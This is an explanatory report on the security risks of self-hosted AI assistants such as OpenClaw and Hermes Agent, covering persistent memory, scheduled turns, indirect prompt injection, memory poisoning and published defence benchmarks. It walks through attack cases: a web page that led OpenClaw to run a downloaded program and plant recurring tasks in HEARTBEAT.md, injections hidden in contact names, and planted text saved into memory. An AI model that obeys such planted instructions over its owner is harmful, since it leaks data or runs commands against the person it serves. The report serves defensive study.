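# Security and Privacy Risks of Open-Source AI Assistants with Persistent Memory and Code Execution

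## How a self-hosted AI assistant works

A self-hosted AI assistant is a program that people install on their own computers and talk to through an ordinary chat app. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and answer mail for its owner, the person who installed it. A large language model reads the owner's request and picks the next step. The software around the model carries out that step and keeps notes on disk, so information from one conversation is available in later ones. The model itself often runs on the servers of an outside company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

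### OpenClaw and its relatives

The best-known assistant of this kind is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, and by early January it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained about the trademark, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026. He didn't like the sound of that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. Around the same time, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, and public interest in the two rose together. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it.

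Most adoption figures come from GitHub, a site where developers share code and users can "star" projects they like. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on 2 March 2026. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) put the number at roughly 389,000 in early September, but this is a rough guide because ClawBeat is a digest that a language model writes from other people's articles. Cochran's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), published on GitHub's own blog, called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. None of these figures measures how many people use OpenClaw, because a star is a bookmark and people don't have to register the copies of free software they run.

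The code changes very quickly. Rudolph (2026), the foundation's community manager, reported in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that version 2.0, released on 30 August, had 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all those the project had ever accepted. Before that, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days. In Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which run to 11 November, the newest stable version is 2026.11.3, dated 10 November. On the same day, the project published 2026.9.37, which adds critical security updates and other fixes to the late-September software. Two owners who both updated that week may therefore be running rather different programs, and a security test from the spring may not apply to either. Two parts of the design, the heartbeat and "dreaming" (both explained below), have already changed substantially.

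Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is the closest rival. It too has persistent memory, reusable skills and links to chat apps. By ClawBeat's count, it grew from about 6,000 stars to 243,000 in six months. NanoClaw is a smaller alternative that runs its agents inside containers, which are closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are consumer agents that run similar errands, but each company controls its own software and outsiders can't inspect the code.

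### The path of one message

Suppose an owner types into Telegram: has the plumber confirmed for Thursday, and if so, can you put it in my calendar?

Telegram delivers the message to the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the owner's machine. *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained* describes the gateway as a hub that connects to WhatsApp, iMessage, Slack, the web page and the command line, and passes each incoming message to the part of the software that runs the model. The gateway also screens senders. According to OpenClaw's README, a stranger who messages the assistant directly must by default go through "pairing", in which the owner approves the request with a code.

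Next the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for this step. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the context must include everything it needs: standing instructions, notes from earlier days, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and skills, and the new message about the plumber. The software puts the instruction files into the prompt before the model starts, so the model doesn't open them itself, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs its own OpenClaw agents.

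The assistant then sends the context to the model. If an outside company hosts that model, the whole context leaves the machine, including any private notes in it. "Self-hosted" therefore describes where the software and files are kept, even though the text may be sent elsewhere. For owners who want to keep the memory-saving step on their own hardware, OpenClaw's *Memory overview* recommends a local model, with local fallbacks in case the first one fails.

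The model returns text, which may be a reply to the owner or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, in this case a mail search for the plumber's name. The model can't search mail by itself, so the surrounding software performs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. With the plumber's email in the context, the model may then request the calendar tool, and the software adds that result too. When the model produces an ordinary reply, the gateway sends it to Telegram and the turn ends. A one-line question can easily take several calls to the model.

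The last step is saving to memory. During the turn, the model can add a line to the day's notes, for example that the plumber is coming on Thursday at nine. When a conversation outgrows the context, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Just before compaction, OpenClaw by default runs a silent turn that prompts the model to store anything important. The messages of this turn never appear in the chat, but whatever the model writes during it stays on disk. A session is the continuous stretch of work that shares one context. When it ends, the software clears the context, and the next session starts from the stored files.

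### Tools and skills

The most powerful tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands. An assistant with a shell can do most of what the owner's user account can, including installing software, moving or deleting files, starting other programs, and sending data over the network. File tools read and write documents. A browser tool opens pages, clicks, and fills in forms. Mail tools read the owner's inbox and send messages under the owner's name.

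In the owner's main session, all of this happens directly on the owner's machine, according to OpenClaw's README, unless the owner sets up a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses running code can reach. The assistant's tools start from a home folder called the workspace, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that a command with a full file path can reach elsewhere on the machine. The assistant's settings, login credentials and stored conversations sit just outside the workspace, under the same parent folder.

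Skills extend what the assistant can do. Each skill is a folder of instructions for a task, often with code. OpenClaw comes with some skills, owners download others, and a workspace can hold its own. If several skills share a name, the workspace copy overrides all others, including the one that came with the software. A malicious skill can do harm through the instructions it gives the model or the code it runs on the computer.

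### The files that make up memory

OpenClaw stores everything it remembers about its owner between sessions as text on disk. Its documentation says, "There is no hidden state." The default instructions that ship with the assistant, in *AGENTS.md*, tell the model the same thing: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity."

| File | What it holds | When it enters the context |
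|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory, and notes on local tools | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of the owner's main private session; not in group chats |
| Daily notes, one dated file per day | Observations, session summaries, raw detail | Today's and yesterday's when the owner starts or resets a session; older ones through search |
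| DREAMS.md | Diary and summaries of the nightly consolidation | Mainly for the owner to review |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for the periodic check | Earlier versions only; current ones ignore it |

The few other files include IDENTITY.md, which holds the assistant's name, and TOOLS.md, which appears in OpenClaw's older list of injected files. The contents of TOOLS.md now belong in a section of AGENTS.md.

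Older daily notes stay out of the context until the model searches for them. Its search tool can match by meaning as well as by keyword, so a question in October can bring up a note from March even if the wording differs. A second tool fetches a particular file or range of lines. A third stores instructions that take effect when a later event occurs, which OpenClaw calls standing intents.

By default, the software also injects at most 20,000 characters from one file and 60,000 (about ten thousand English words) from all of them together. If MEMORY.md grows too long, the software cuts the excess from the copy in the context but leaves the file on disk unchanged. An owner who opens the file to check what the assistant knows may therefore read lines that the model never received.

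The owner can edit these files with any text editor, and so can the model. Bau Lab stresses how simple this makes the system, because an agent can read, change and extend any of the files that shape its behaviour, and the changes take effect without compilation or approval. This matters for security because the model can rewrite the file that contains its own restrictions.

A rule in these files, such as a line in AGENTS.md that forbids payments without the owner's consent, works only as long as the model follows it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, memory can record that an action needs approval, but owners should use the approval settings, the sandbox and the scheduler for hard limits. The documentation also recommends writing preferences in USER.md as present-tense commands without dates and keeping the history in the daily notes. This probably helps the model apply the preferences,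 but it also makes a stored fact about the owner look just like an order from the owner.

OpenClaw records the provenance of stored text, meaning where it came from and how far that source is trusted. If the record marks MEMORY.md or USER.md as untrusted, OpenClaw leaves that file out of the automatic context and logs a warning.

### Dreaming

Daily notes pile up, and most of what they contain is useless a week later. OpenClaw uses a background process called dreaming to move the more durable items into MEMORY.md. Owners had to switch it on in earlier releases. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, it is on by default and runs at 3 a.m.

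It has three phases. The "light" phase collects recent notes, records of what the model searched for and, where available, transcripts of conversations, and removes duplicates. The "REM" phase summarises recurring themes. Neither of them touches MEMORY.md. The "deep" phase gives every candidate a score, built from six signals with these weights:

score = 0.30 × relevance + 0.24 × frequency + 0.15 × query diversity + 0.15 × recency + 0.10 × consolidation + 0.06 × conceptual richness

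Relevance is how well the entry matched the searches that found it. Frequency counts the entry's short-term signals, and query diversity counts the different searches in live conversations that found it. Consolidation measures whether the entry came back on several days. Recency fades with time, and conceptual richness reflects how densely topic tags occur in the passage. Entries picked out by the first two phases get a small bonus. To go further, an entry must clear thresholds for score, number of recalls and number of distinct queries, which were 0.8, three and three in earlier releases.

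The software then drops every remaining candidate that came from an untrusted source or that the system generated itself. A model, this time without access to tools, decides which of the remaining candidates to add, which to merge with existing entries and which old entries they replace. It returns only those decisions, and ordinary code composes the new text from the source notes. The code rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries. The software saves the previous version of MEMORY.md in a database and writes a short summary of the changes to DREAMS.md.

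Nearly half of the score (0.49) measures repetition, through frequency, query diversity and recurrence over days. No part of the score measures whether an entry is true, so a false statement that keeps coming up would score as well as a true one. Keeping planted text out therefore depends on the provenance check.

According to an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation, the software removed personal and sensitive content from transcripts before dreaming used them. According to the current page, it does not mask secrets in them. Dreaming can use only interactive conversations, but those are where an owner is most likely to have typed a password.

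### Acting without a request

Owners often describe OpenClaw as autonomous or always on. *OpenClaw Architecture*, a series on the software's internals, gives a simple explanation for this. A timer, a finished background command, or a signal from another online service can start a turn, and the assistant handles these inputs in the same loop as the owner's messages.

The heartbeat is the best-known timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a version in which the software started a turn in the owner's main session every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, so that the model could bring up anything that needed attention. The owner could leave a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. A later version moved the checklist from the workspace to the scheduler's database. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the default prompt in that version told the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from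 earlier chats. It also told the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and the owner then saw nothing.

In the current design, an ordinary scheduled job called the "Proactive check" replaces the special heartbeat, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Each new installation gets one. It runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider sets another interval, waits until the assistant is idle, uses the main conversation and reports to the owner's private chat. If the owner deletes it, it stays deleted. Current versions ignore HEARTBEAT.md, although descriptions of OpenClaw from the first half of 2026 will list it. The page doesn't date the change, but the upgrade tool handles heartbeat settings from July 2026 onward, so the change must have come after that.

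Half-hourly checks add up to as many as 48 turns a day that nobody typed. Owners can also add their own jobs, such as going through the inbox each morning. A job can share a conversation's history or start with a fresh context. It can also have a private notepad, called the "scratch", which the model may update while the job runs. The notepad is persistent memory too, although it is stored in a database rather than in the workspace files. Hermes Agent works similarly. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* distinguishes a heartbeat, which repeats an instruction inside the current conversation, from a scheduled job, which opens a new isolated session each time. The Hermes heartbeat enters the conversation as a plain user message, in the same form as one the owner typed.

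### Instructions and data in one stream

All of these inputs go into the context, which the model receives as one long sequence of text. Markers label parts of the text as standing instructions, the owner's words or tool output. Developers train models to take these labels into account, but the labels only influence the model, and nothing in its architecture prevents it from treating a sentence in an email as a command.

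Older kinds of software can keep instructions separate from data. A database, for example, can accept a query and a customer's name through separate channels, so it won't execute the name, whatever it contains. A language model has only one channel. It follows the owner's request because it can recognize instructions in ordinary prose, so it may also follow instructions in the plumber's email.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the owner's computer or chat account, only a way to get the text to the model.

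Persistent memory complicates this further because it can change where text appears in the context. When the assistant reads a web page, the page enters the context as tool output. If the model copies a sentence from the page into MEMORY.md and the provenance check doesn't catch it, the next session starts with that sentence among the standing files, beside the owner's rules.

### What memory and a shell add to a chatbot

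If the owner of a chatbot with neither memory nor tools pastes in an email that contains a hidden instruction, the chatbot may give a misleading summary. The owner reads the summary before acting on it, and the instruction has no further effect on the chatbot once the window is closed.

If an assistant has a shell and a mail tool, a malicious email can lead it to delete a folder or forward the inbox, possibly before the owner has read any of its reply. If it has memory but no tools, the damage is slower, and it may still be repeating a falsehood from the email weeks after the owner deleted the message. An assistant with both memory and tools can act on the stored falsehood in a later session where every message is harmless, so the owner won't find the cause by looking through that session. If the assistant also runs on a timer, this can happen in a session that no person takes part in.

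Real chatbots now have more features than the one in this comparison. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories, which the model added to mainly on clear cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, also called dreaming, that curates memories from past chats. Both hosted and self-hosted assistants can therefore have background memory, but OpenClaw keeps its memory files on the owner's disk. The owner can open and correct them, and can keep a private backup that records each change, as OpenClaw recommends. Other programs running under the owner's account can generally open them too, as can any command the model runs in the shell.

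## How text from a stranger becomes an instruction

An assistant that reads its owner's email also reads messages from strangers. Any of those messages can carry an indirect prompt injection, which the assistant passes to the model as part of its normal work.

### From inbox to tool call

Suppose the owner asks again whether the plumber has confirmed, but the inbox now also holds a stranger's message with the word "plumber" in the subject line. After a few ordinary sentences, the stranger asks the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The mail search returns both messages, and the software adds them to the context as tool output. If the model treats the stranger's request as part of the job, it returns one tool call to find the statement and another to send it. A tool call doesn't record which sentence in the context prompted it, so the software carries out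 both, and the owner may see only a reply about the plumber.

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, defines the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and memory. The model should follow s and u, but not instructions in d. An injection succeeds when an attacker has written part of d and the model acts on it against the intent of s or u.

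Models make this mistake partly because owners do want them to act on outside text. If an owner says "do what the school's email asks", the school's sentences become legitimate instructions, so a model that ignored all outside text would be useless. Attackers exploit this by writing text that poses as the owner or makes an unwanted action look like a step the owner's task requires. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at Google DeepMind, the strongest attacking model was better than weaker ones at making the action look like a required step.

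Outside text can reach the model as tool output or inside the owner's own message. Mail, web pages and documents that the assistant fetches normally arrive as tool output, without the owner clicking on anything. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed the assistant retrieving a web page whose embedded text overrode the owner's request, so that it printed the attacker's chosen words instead of doing the task. A photo, contact or map location that the owner shares in the chat arrives inside the owner's message, which the model is meant to follow. OpenClaw's pairing codes don't help in either case, because they check who is messaging the assistant, not who wrote the text it reads.

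### A web page and a contact card

In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), working for the security firm HiddenLayer, demonstrated the first route. They put an instruction in a web page and asked OpenClaw to summarise the page. The model instead requested a shell command that downloaded a program from the researchers' server and ran it. OpenClaw showed no approval prompt, and the command ran outside any sandbox. The program then added lines to HEARTBEAT.md. At that time, OpenClaw loaded this file into the model's standing instructions and by default told the model to carry out the tasks in it every 30 minutes. As a result, the assistant kept checking the researchers' server for new instructions.

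The page imitated the markers that OpenClaw used for the model's private reasoning, so the injected text looked like a conclusion the model had already reached. According to McCauley and colleagues, this made the attack more reliable and let them use a much simpler text. They name neither the model nor the OpenClaw version, but they published on 3 February 2026, when the project was ten weeks old. Their demonstration proves that the route existed, but it doesn't show how often it worked, because they don't report how many attempts failed.

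Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes the second route, tested with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and an OpenClaw release from before version 2026.4.23. Imperva, also a security firm, first hid an instruction in an image, in colours close to the background, but the model didn't follow it. When the researchers put much the same instruction in the name field of a shared contact, the assistant downloaded and ran their test script, which only created an empty file. The attack also worked through a contact file in the common vCard format and through the label of a map location. The chat app cuts off long contact names, so an owner who passed the contact on to the assistant would have seen nothing odd.

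Imperva's explanation is that developers have trained models much more on image attacks, which are well known, than on attacks through contact names. But OpenClaw also put the name inside the owner's message, set off only by punctuation that a contact name can also contain. The model therefore had no sure way to tell where the name ended and the owner's words began. The tests don't show which cause mattered more. OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate channel for untrusted data. This addresses the formatting, but models may still be poorly trained on unusual kinds of message. Imperva saw similar patterns in other assistants.

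### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers train models on examples of injection so that the models learn to carry on with the owner's task. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. OpenAI says it trains the attacker and several defending models together (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and completing their original tasks. Without the second condition, the defenders could score perfectly by ignoring all outside text. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods, so they keep training on new attacks.

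This defence is limited by which attacks come up in training, and Imperva's contact names may be an example of an attack that training missed. The trained model also still receives its input as a single stream of text, so it learns only a strong tendency to ignore embedded instructions, which an unusual enough message can still overcome.

### Marking outside text as untrusted

Spotlighting means putting markers around outside text to label it as untrusted for the model. In early 2026, OpenClaw did this for Gmail messages, pages from its web-fetching tool and automatic messages from other online services. It left much other material unlabeled. The software also removed exact copies of its own markers from incoming text, so that a web page couldn't use a fake marker to end the untrusted section early. McCauley and colleagues found that near copies got through the filter and that the model accepted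 them as markers. A stricter filter would catch those, but spotlighting would still work only if the model treated the labeled text as untrusted.

A written rule can do a similar job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes agent software whose prompt includes a short policy that tool output may supply a value for the next step, such as a file path, but may not determine what that step is. Reflection tested the rule on eleven models with two sets of tasks, each time planting the same message, written to look as if it came from the user. On the first set, the rule cut the attack success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. On the second, GPT-OSS-120B followed the message 11.6% of the time even with the rule.

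The rule changed the share of ordinary tasks completed only slightly, by between −5.2 and +6.6 percentage points depending on the model and the task set. A single task in the smaller set accounted for 1.7 points. The test used the same planted message throughout, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work against an attacker who rewrites the message to get around it.

### Separate detectors

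A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks incoming text for injections before the main model acts on it. *CounterSteer* (2026) compares two detectors with other defences on small downloadable models. The attackers could rewrite their texts over six rounds, and the table shows the average attack success rate.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
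| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 37.7% |
| PromptGuard-2, a detector | 52.7% | 67.0% | 36.9% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 16.6% | 36.0% | – |
| SecAlign, a form of injection training | 16.0% | – | – |
| "Prompt sandwich": the owner's request repeated after the outside text | 48.9% | – | – |
| CounterSteer, which adjusts the model's internal signals | 17.5% | 18.8% | 30.7% |

PromptGuard-2 flagged texts throughout but made little difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the attackers' starting texts alone accounted for 49.9 of the 52.7 points, so the attackers hardly needed to rewrite them. PIGuard did much better on the same model, but on Qwen3-30B more than a third of attacks still succeeded against it. The method that gives *CounterSteer* its name needs access to the model's internals, so an assistant's owner can't use it with a model rented from a company.

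Some systems use a full language model as the judge. McCauley and colleagues point out that the judge also has to read the suspicious text, so the attacker can include instructions for it. They also found that OpenClaw called its language model from many places in its code, which left no single point where an owner could attach a detector.

### How often current models resist

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report issued with the model, gives one of the highest published resistance figures. Against attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email, resistance rose from 78.1% for GPT-5.1 to 97.9% for GPT-5.2 and 99.8% for GPT-5.4. Against attacks through function calls, another form of tool use, it fell from 100% to 99.6% and then 97.8% over the same three models. OpenAI took both tests from data it used for training and warns that they don't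 measure how well a model handles new attacks.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested models inside OpenClaw, reports very different results for GPT-5.4. Indirect attacks succeeded 59.1% of the time against it, 65.0% against GPT-5.2 and 12.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw's code is probably not the main cause, because GPT-5.4 did about as badly (58.1%) in OpenAI's software for building agents. Attacks meant to send confidential mail to the wrong recipient succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw.

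OpenAI has since dropped the connector and function-call tests because recent models score near the top. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks come from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training. Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions, supplied an outside test with 1,810 attacks from its early-2026 rounds. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

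A fixed test set shows how a model handles texts written in advance, while an adaptive attacker sees what the model did, revises the text and tries again. The next table compares results from both kinds of test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran both on the same 1,024 web-browsing tasks. For the last three models, the fixed figures come from Reflection's first task set and the adaptive ones from Google DeepMind's tests, so those rows are only a rough comparison.

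| Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Adaptive attempts per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | up to 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | up to 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | up to 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 95% | up to 150 | Reflection; Kurakin and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% | up to 150 | Reflection; Kurakin and colleagues |
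| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | up to 150 | Reflection; Kurakin and colleagues |

In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attackers succeeded more often at corrupting the model's answer than at making the model change something in an application. The success rates were 40.6% and 7.9% for Sonnet 5, and 81.4% and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. The lower figures better indicate how often an assistant would take a harmful action.

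Google DeepMind's test used 100 invented scenarios. In one, the user books a tutoring session while the attacker tries to make the model record a set of health readings. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams of two, shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts on each scenario. An attempt succeeded only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the inputs the attacker wanted. Google's most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts and in 66% when they used all 320.

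This doesn't mean that a third of determined attackers would rob an owner who uses Argon. The researchers chose harmless target actions to measure whether the model obeys the wrong person when it can't rely on its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model that records unwanted health readings might still refuse to send a password, although Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result. They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, attacks on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, but the attacker was a weaker model with only 25 attempts.

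### What a small failure rate adds up to

If an assistant resists 99.8% of attempts, 0.2% succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.002, this is about 10% for 50 attempts and 63% for 500. Those 500 attempts could arrive as 500 emails to an assistant that reads its owner's mail all day.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula puts the chance of a breach within 200 attempts at practically 100%. The measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because almost every attempt fails in some scenarios, while attempts soon succeed in others.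 In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the original attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.49% of the time. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would have about a 27% chance of at least one success, but the attackers reached 65% because they learned from their failures. An attacker can do much of this learning in private by installing OpenClaw with a popular model and practising on it. Assistants that run the same model also tend to share its weaknesses, so a message that works on one may well work on many.

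### Whether better models will solve the problem

Newer models resist better in several tests. Against the same attacker, with the full budget of attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of Google DeepMind's scenarios, 3.8 Flash in 10% and 4 Argon in 66%. When Gemini 3.6 Flash was the attacker, it failed against 4 Argon in every scenario within 150 attempts. *Divide and Inject* (2026), which also used adaptive attackers, found that attacks on email tasks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 37% against GPT-5.6 Luna. On tasks in the work-chat program Slack, the rates were 89% and zero.

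Recent models are also harder for people to break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts and broke each of the 13 models at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

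But automated attackers can succeed where people fail. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could break GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the same competition, compared with 13% for people. More capable models also make better attackers. In Google DeepMind's tests, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Argon as the attacker cut the average resistance of seven defending models from 38.7% to 23.1%. An owner who keeps an older model therefore becomes easier to attack as attackers switch to better models.

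General ability alone doesn't protect a model. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on ordinary benchmarks, yet the adaptive attackers succeeded against them in nearly every scenario. *INFUSE* (2026) found attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model can look safe because it misses the planted text or can't carry out the attacker's task, so GPT-5-Nano's low rate may not mean it resists attacks.

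The evidence suggests that developers who train specifically against injection can make attacks much rarer and harder to carry out, but no model has yet held out against a strong attacker with many attempts. A model can also refuse an instruction in an email and still copy it into memory. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should include more than a hardened model. For the same reason, some designs limit what an assistant can do after someone has deceived it.

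The choice of model also affects privacy. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. An owner who wants to keep private notes off a company's servers would pick an open-weight model, and may give up much of the resistance that Argon showed. A hosted model isn't automatically safer, though, since Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside defences switched off, did no better than those three.

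## How a planted instruction survives in memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into an assistant's persistent memory, where it steers later sessions. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note contains an instruction to name Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries instead, and the model saves this as a rule. The note later disappears, but when the owner asks for a routine summary in a new session, the assistant writes a complete one with Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

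An ordinary injection must be in the context at the moment it does harm, but in memory poisoning the attacker's text needs to be there only once. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) sets three conditions for such an attack: the attacker's influence must persist in storage, enter the context of a later session, and change what the model does there. The attack can work even if the original wording is lost. For example, if the model summarizes a long email as one line about Harbor Clearing, an owner who searches the memory files for the original sentence will find nothing.

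The attack has up to five stages. Outside text enters the context (entry), the assistant saves some version of it (storage), a later session loads that version (retrieval), and the model follows it (action). The assistant may then save a record of what it did, which puts more copies into memory (spread).

### How outside text gets saved

A planted instruction reaches the model the same way as in any indirect prompt injection, so the first new step is storing it in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. In the simplest, a web page or email tells the model to remember something, and the model does.

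The assistant's own rules can also cause it to save planted text to memory. If it is supposed to save whatever seems relevant, an attacker can supply a plausible claim with no command in it, such as a fake office policy on where to re-enter a Wi-Fi password. Compaction can preserve planted text too, because the summary may draw on everything in the context, including what the attacker wrote. An attacker can send a text long enough to trigger compaction while the planted statement is still in the context. Some assistants also turn a finished task into a reusable skill, which may include a step the attacker added. Hermes Agent did this in the tests, but OpenClaw didn't.

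Dash and colleagues ran both assistants with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks got into memory 34.25% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. The attacks that got in influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

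Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw, storing plausible facts that came without a command 64.50% of the time, compared with 8.33% for OpenClaw. It also adds its saved memory to the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, fetched memories only when the model called the search tool. These features help Hermes remember its owner's wishes, but they also make it easier to poison. The exact rates may differ in real use, because the researchers tested only one model and, for email, Slack and web pages, gave it the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool.

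### Measuring each stage

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, published in November, follow a planted text through all five stages. They write Mₜ for the contents of memory after session t, and τₜ for the record of that session, which includes the owner's request, the tool calls, their results and the reply. Memory then changes according to

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

In words, the new memory is the old memory updated with the record of the latest session. U stands for whatever the memory system does during the update, such as extracting facts, merging entries or linking notes. When the owner makes a request xₜ, the system looks up

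cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here ρ is the search method, and cₜ is the text it finds and adds to the context. The attacker can't change the update U or the search ρ. The attacker adds text to one tool result in session t₀, and that text becomes part of the session's record. It can affect later sessions only through both the update and the search.

Three rates describe what happens next:

- The insertion rate is the share of runs in which memory contains the planted text after session t₀.
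- The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which the search returns it.
- The later-task rate is the share of all later sessions in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted.

A language model checks whether the text is present, and it counts rewordings and fragments as well as exact copies. A high insertion rate therefore doesn't mean memory holds the whole instruction.

The benchmark has 155 runs. In each run, an assistant works through 3 to 60 tasks, one per session. In 93 runs, all the tasks belong to one area (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the areas, and the last 31 repeat those mixed runs after a long history of harmless conversations. The attacker's goals include getting the assistant to transfer $10 to a given account and to recommend a particular hotel.

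The assistant ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a network of facts, and Mem0 stores a collection of extracted facts. Letta has a small core that it always loads, plus searchable archives. Memora links facts to the conversations they came from. The table covers the 93 single-area runs.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Action, given retrieval | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised attack |
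|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

A planted instruction affects a later task only if the memory system retrieves it and the model then acts on it, so the share of later tasks affected is the product of those two rates. That share is 21.02% for A-MEM (0.8984 × 0.2339, allowing for rounding) and 7.76% for Graphiti (0.3343 × 0.2321). Both systems saved the planted text almost every time, and the model followed it about equally often once it was retrieved, so the difference comes almost entirely from how often each system retrieved it.

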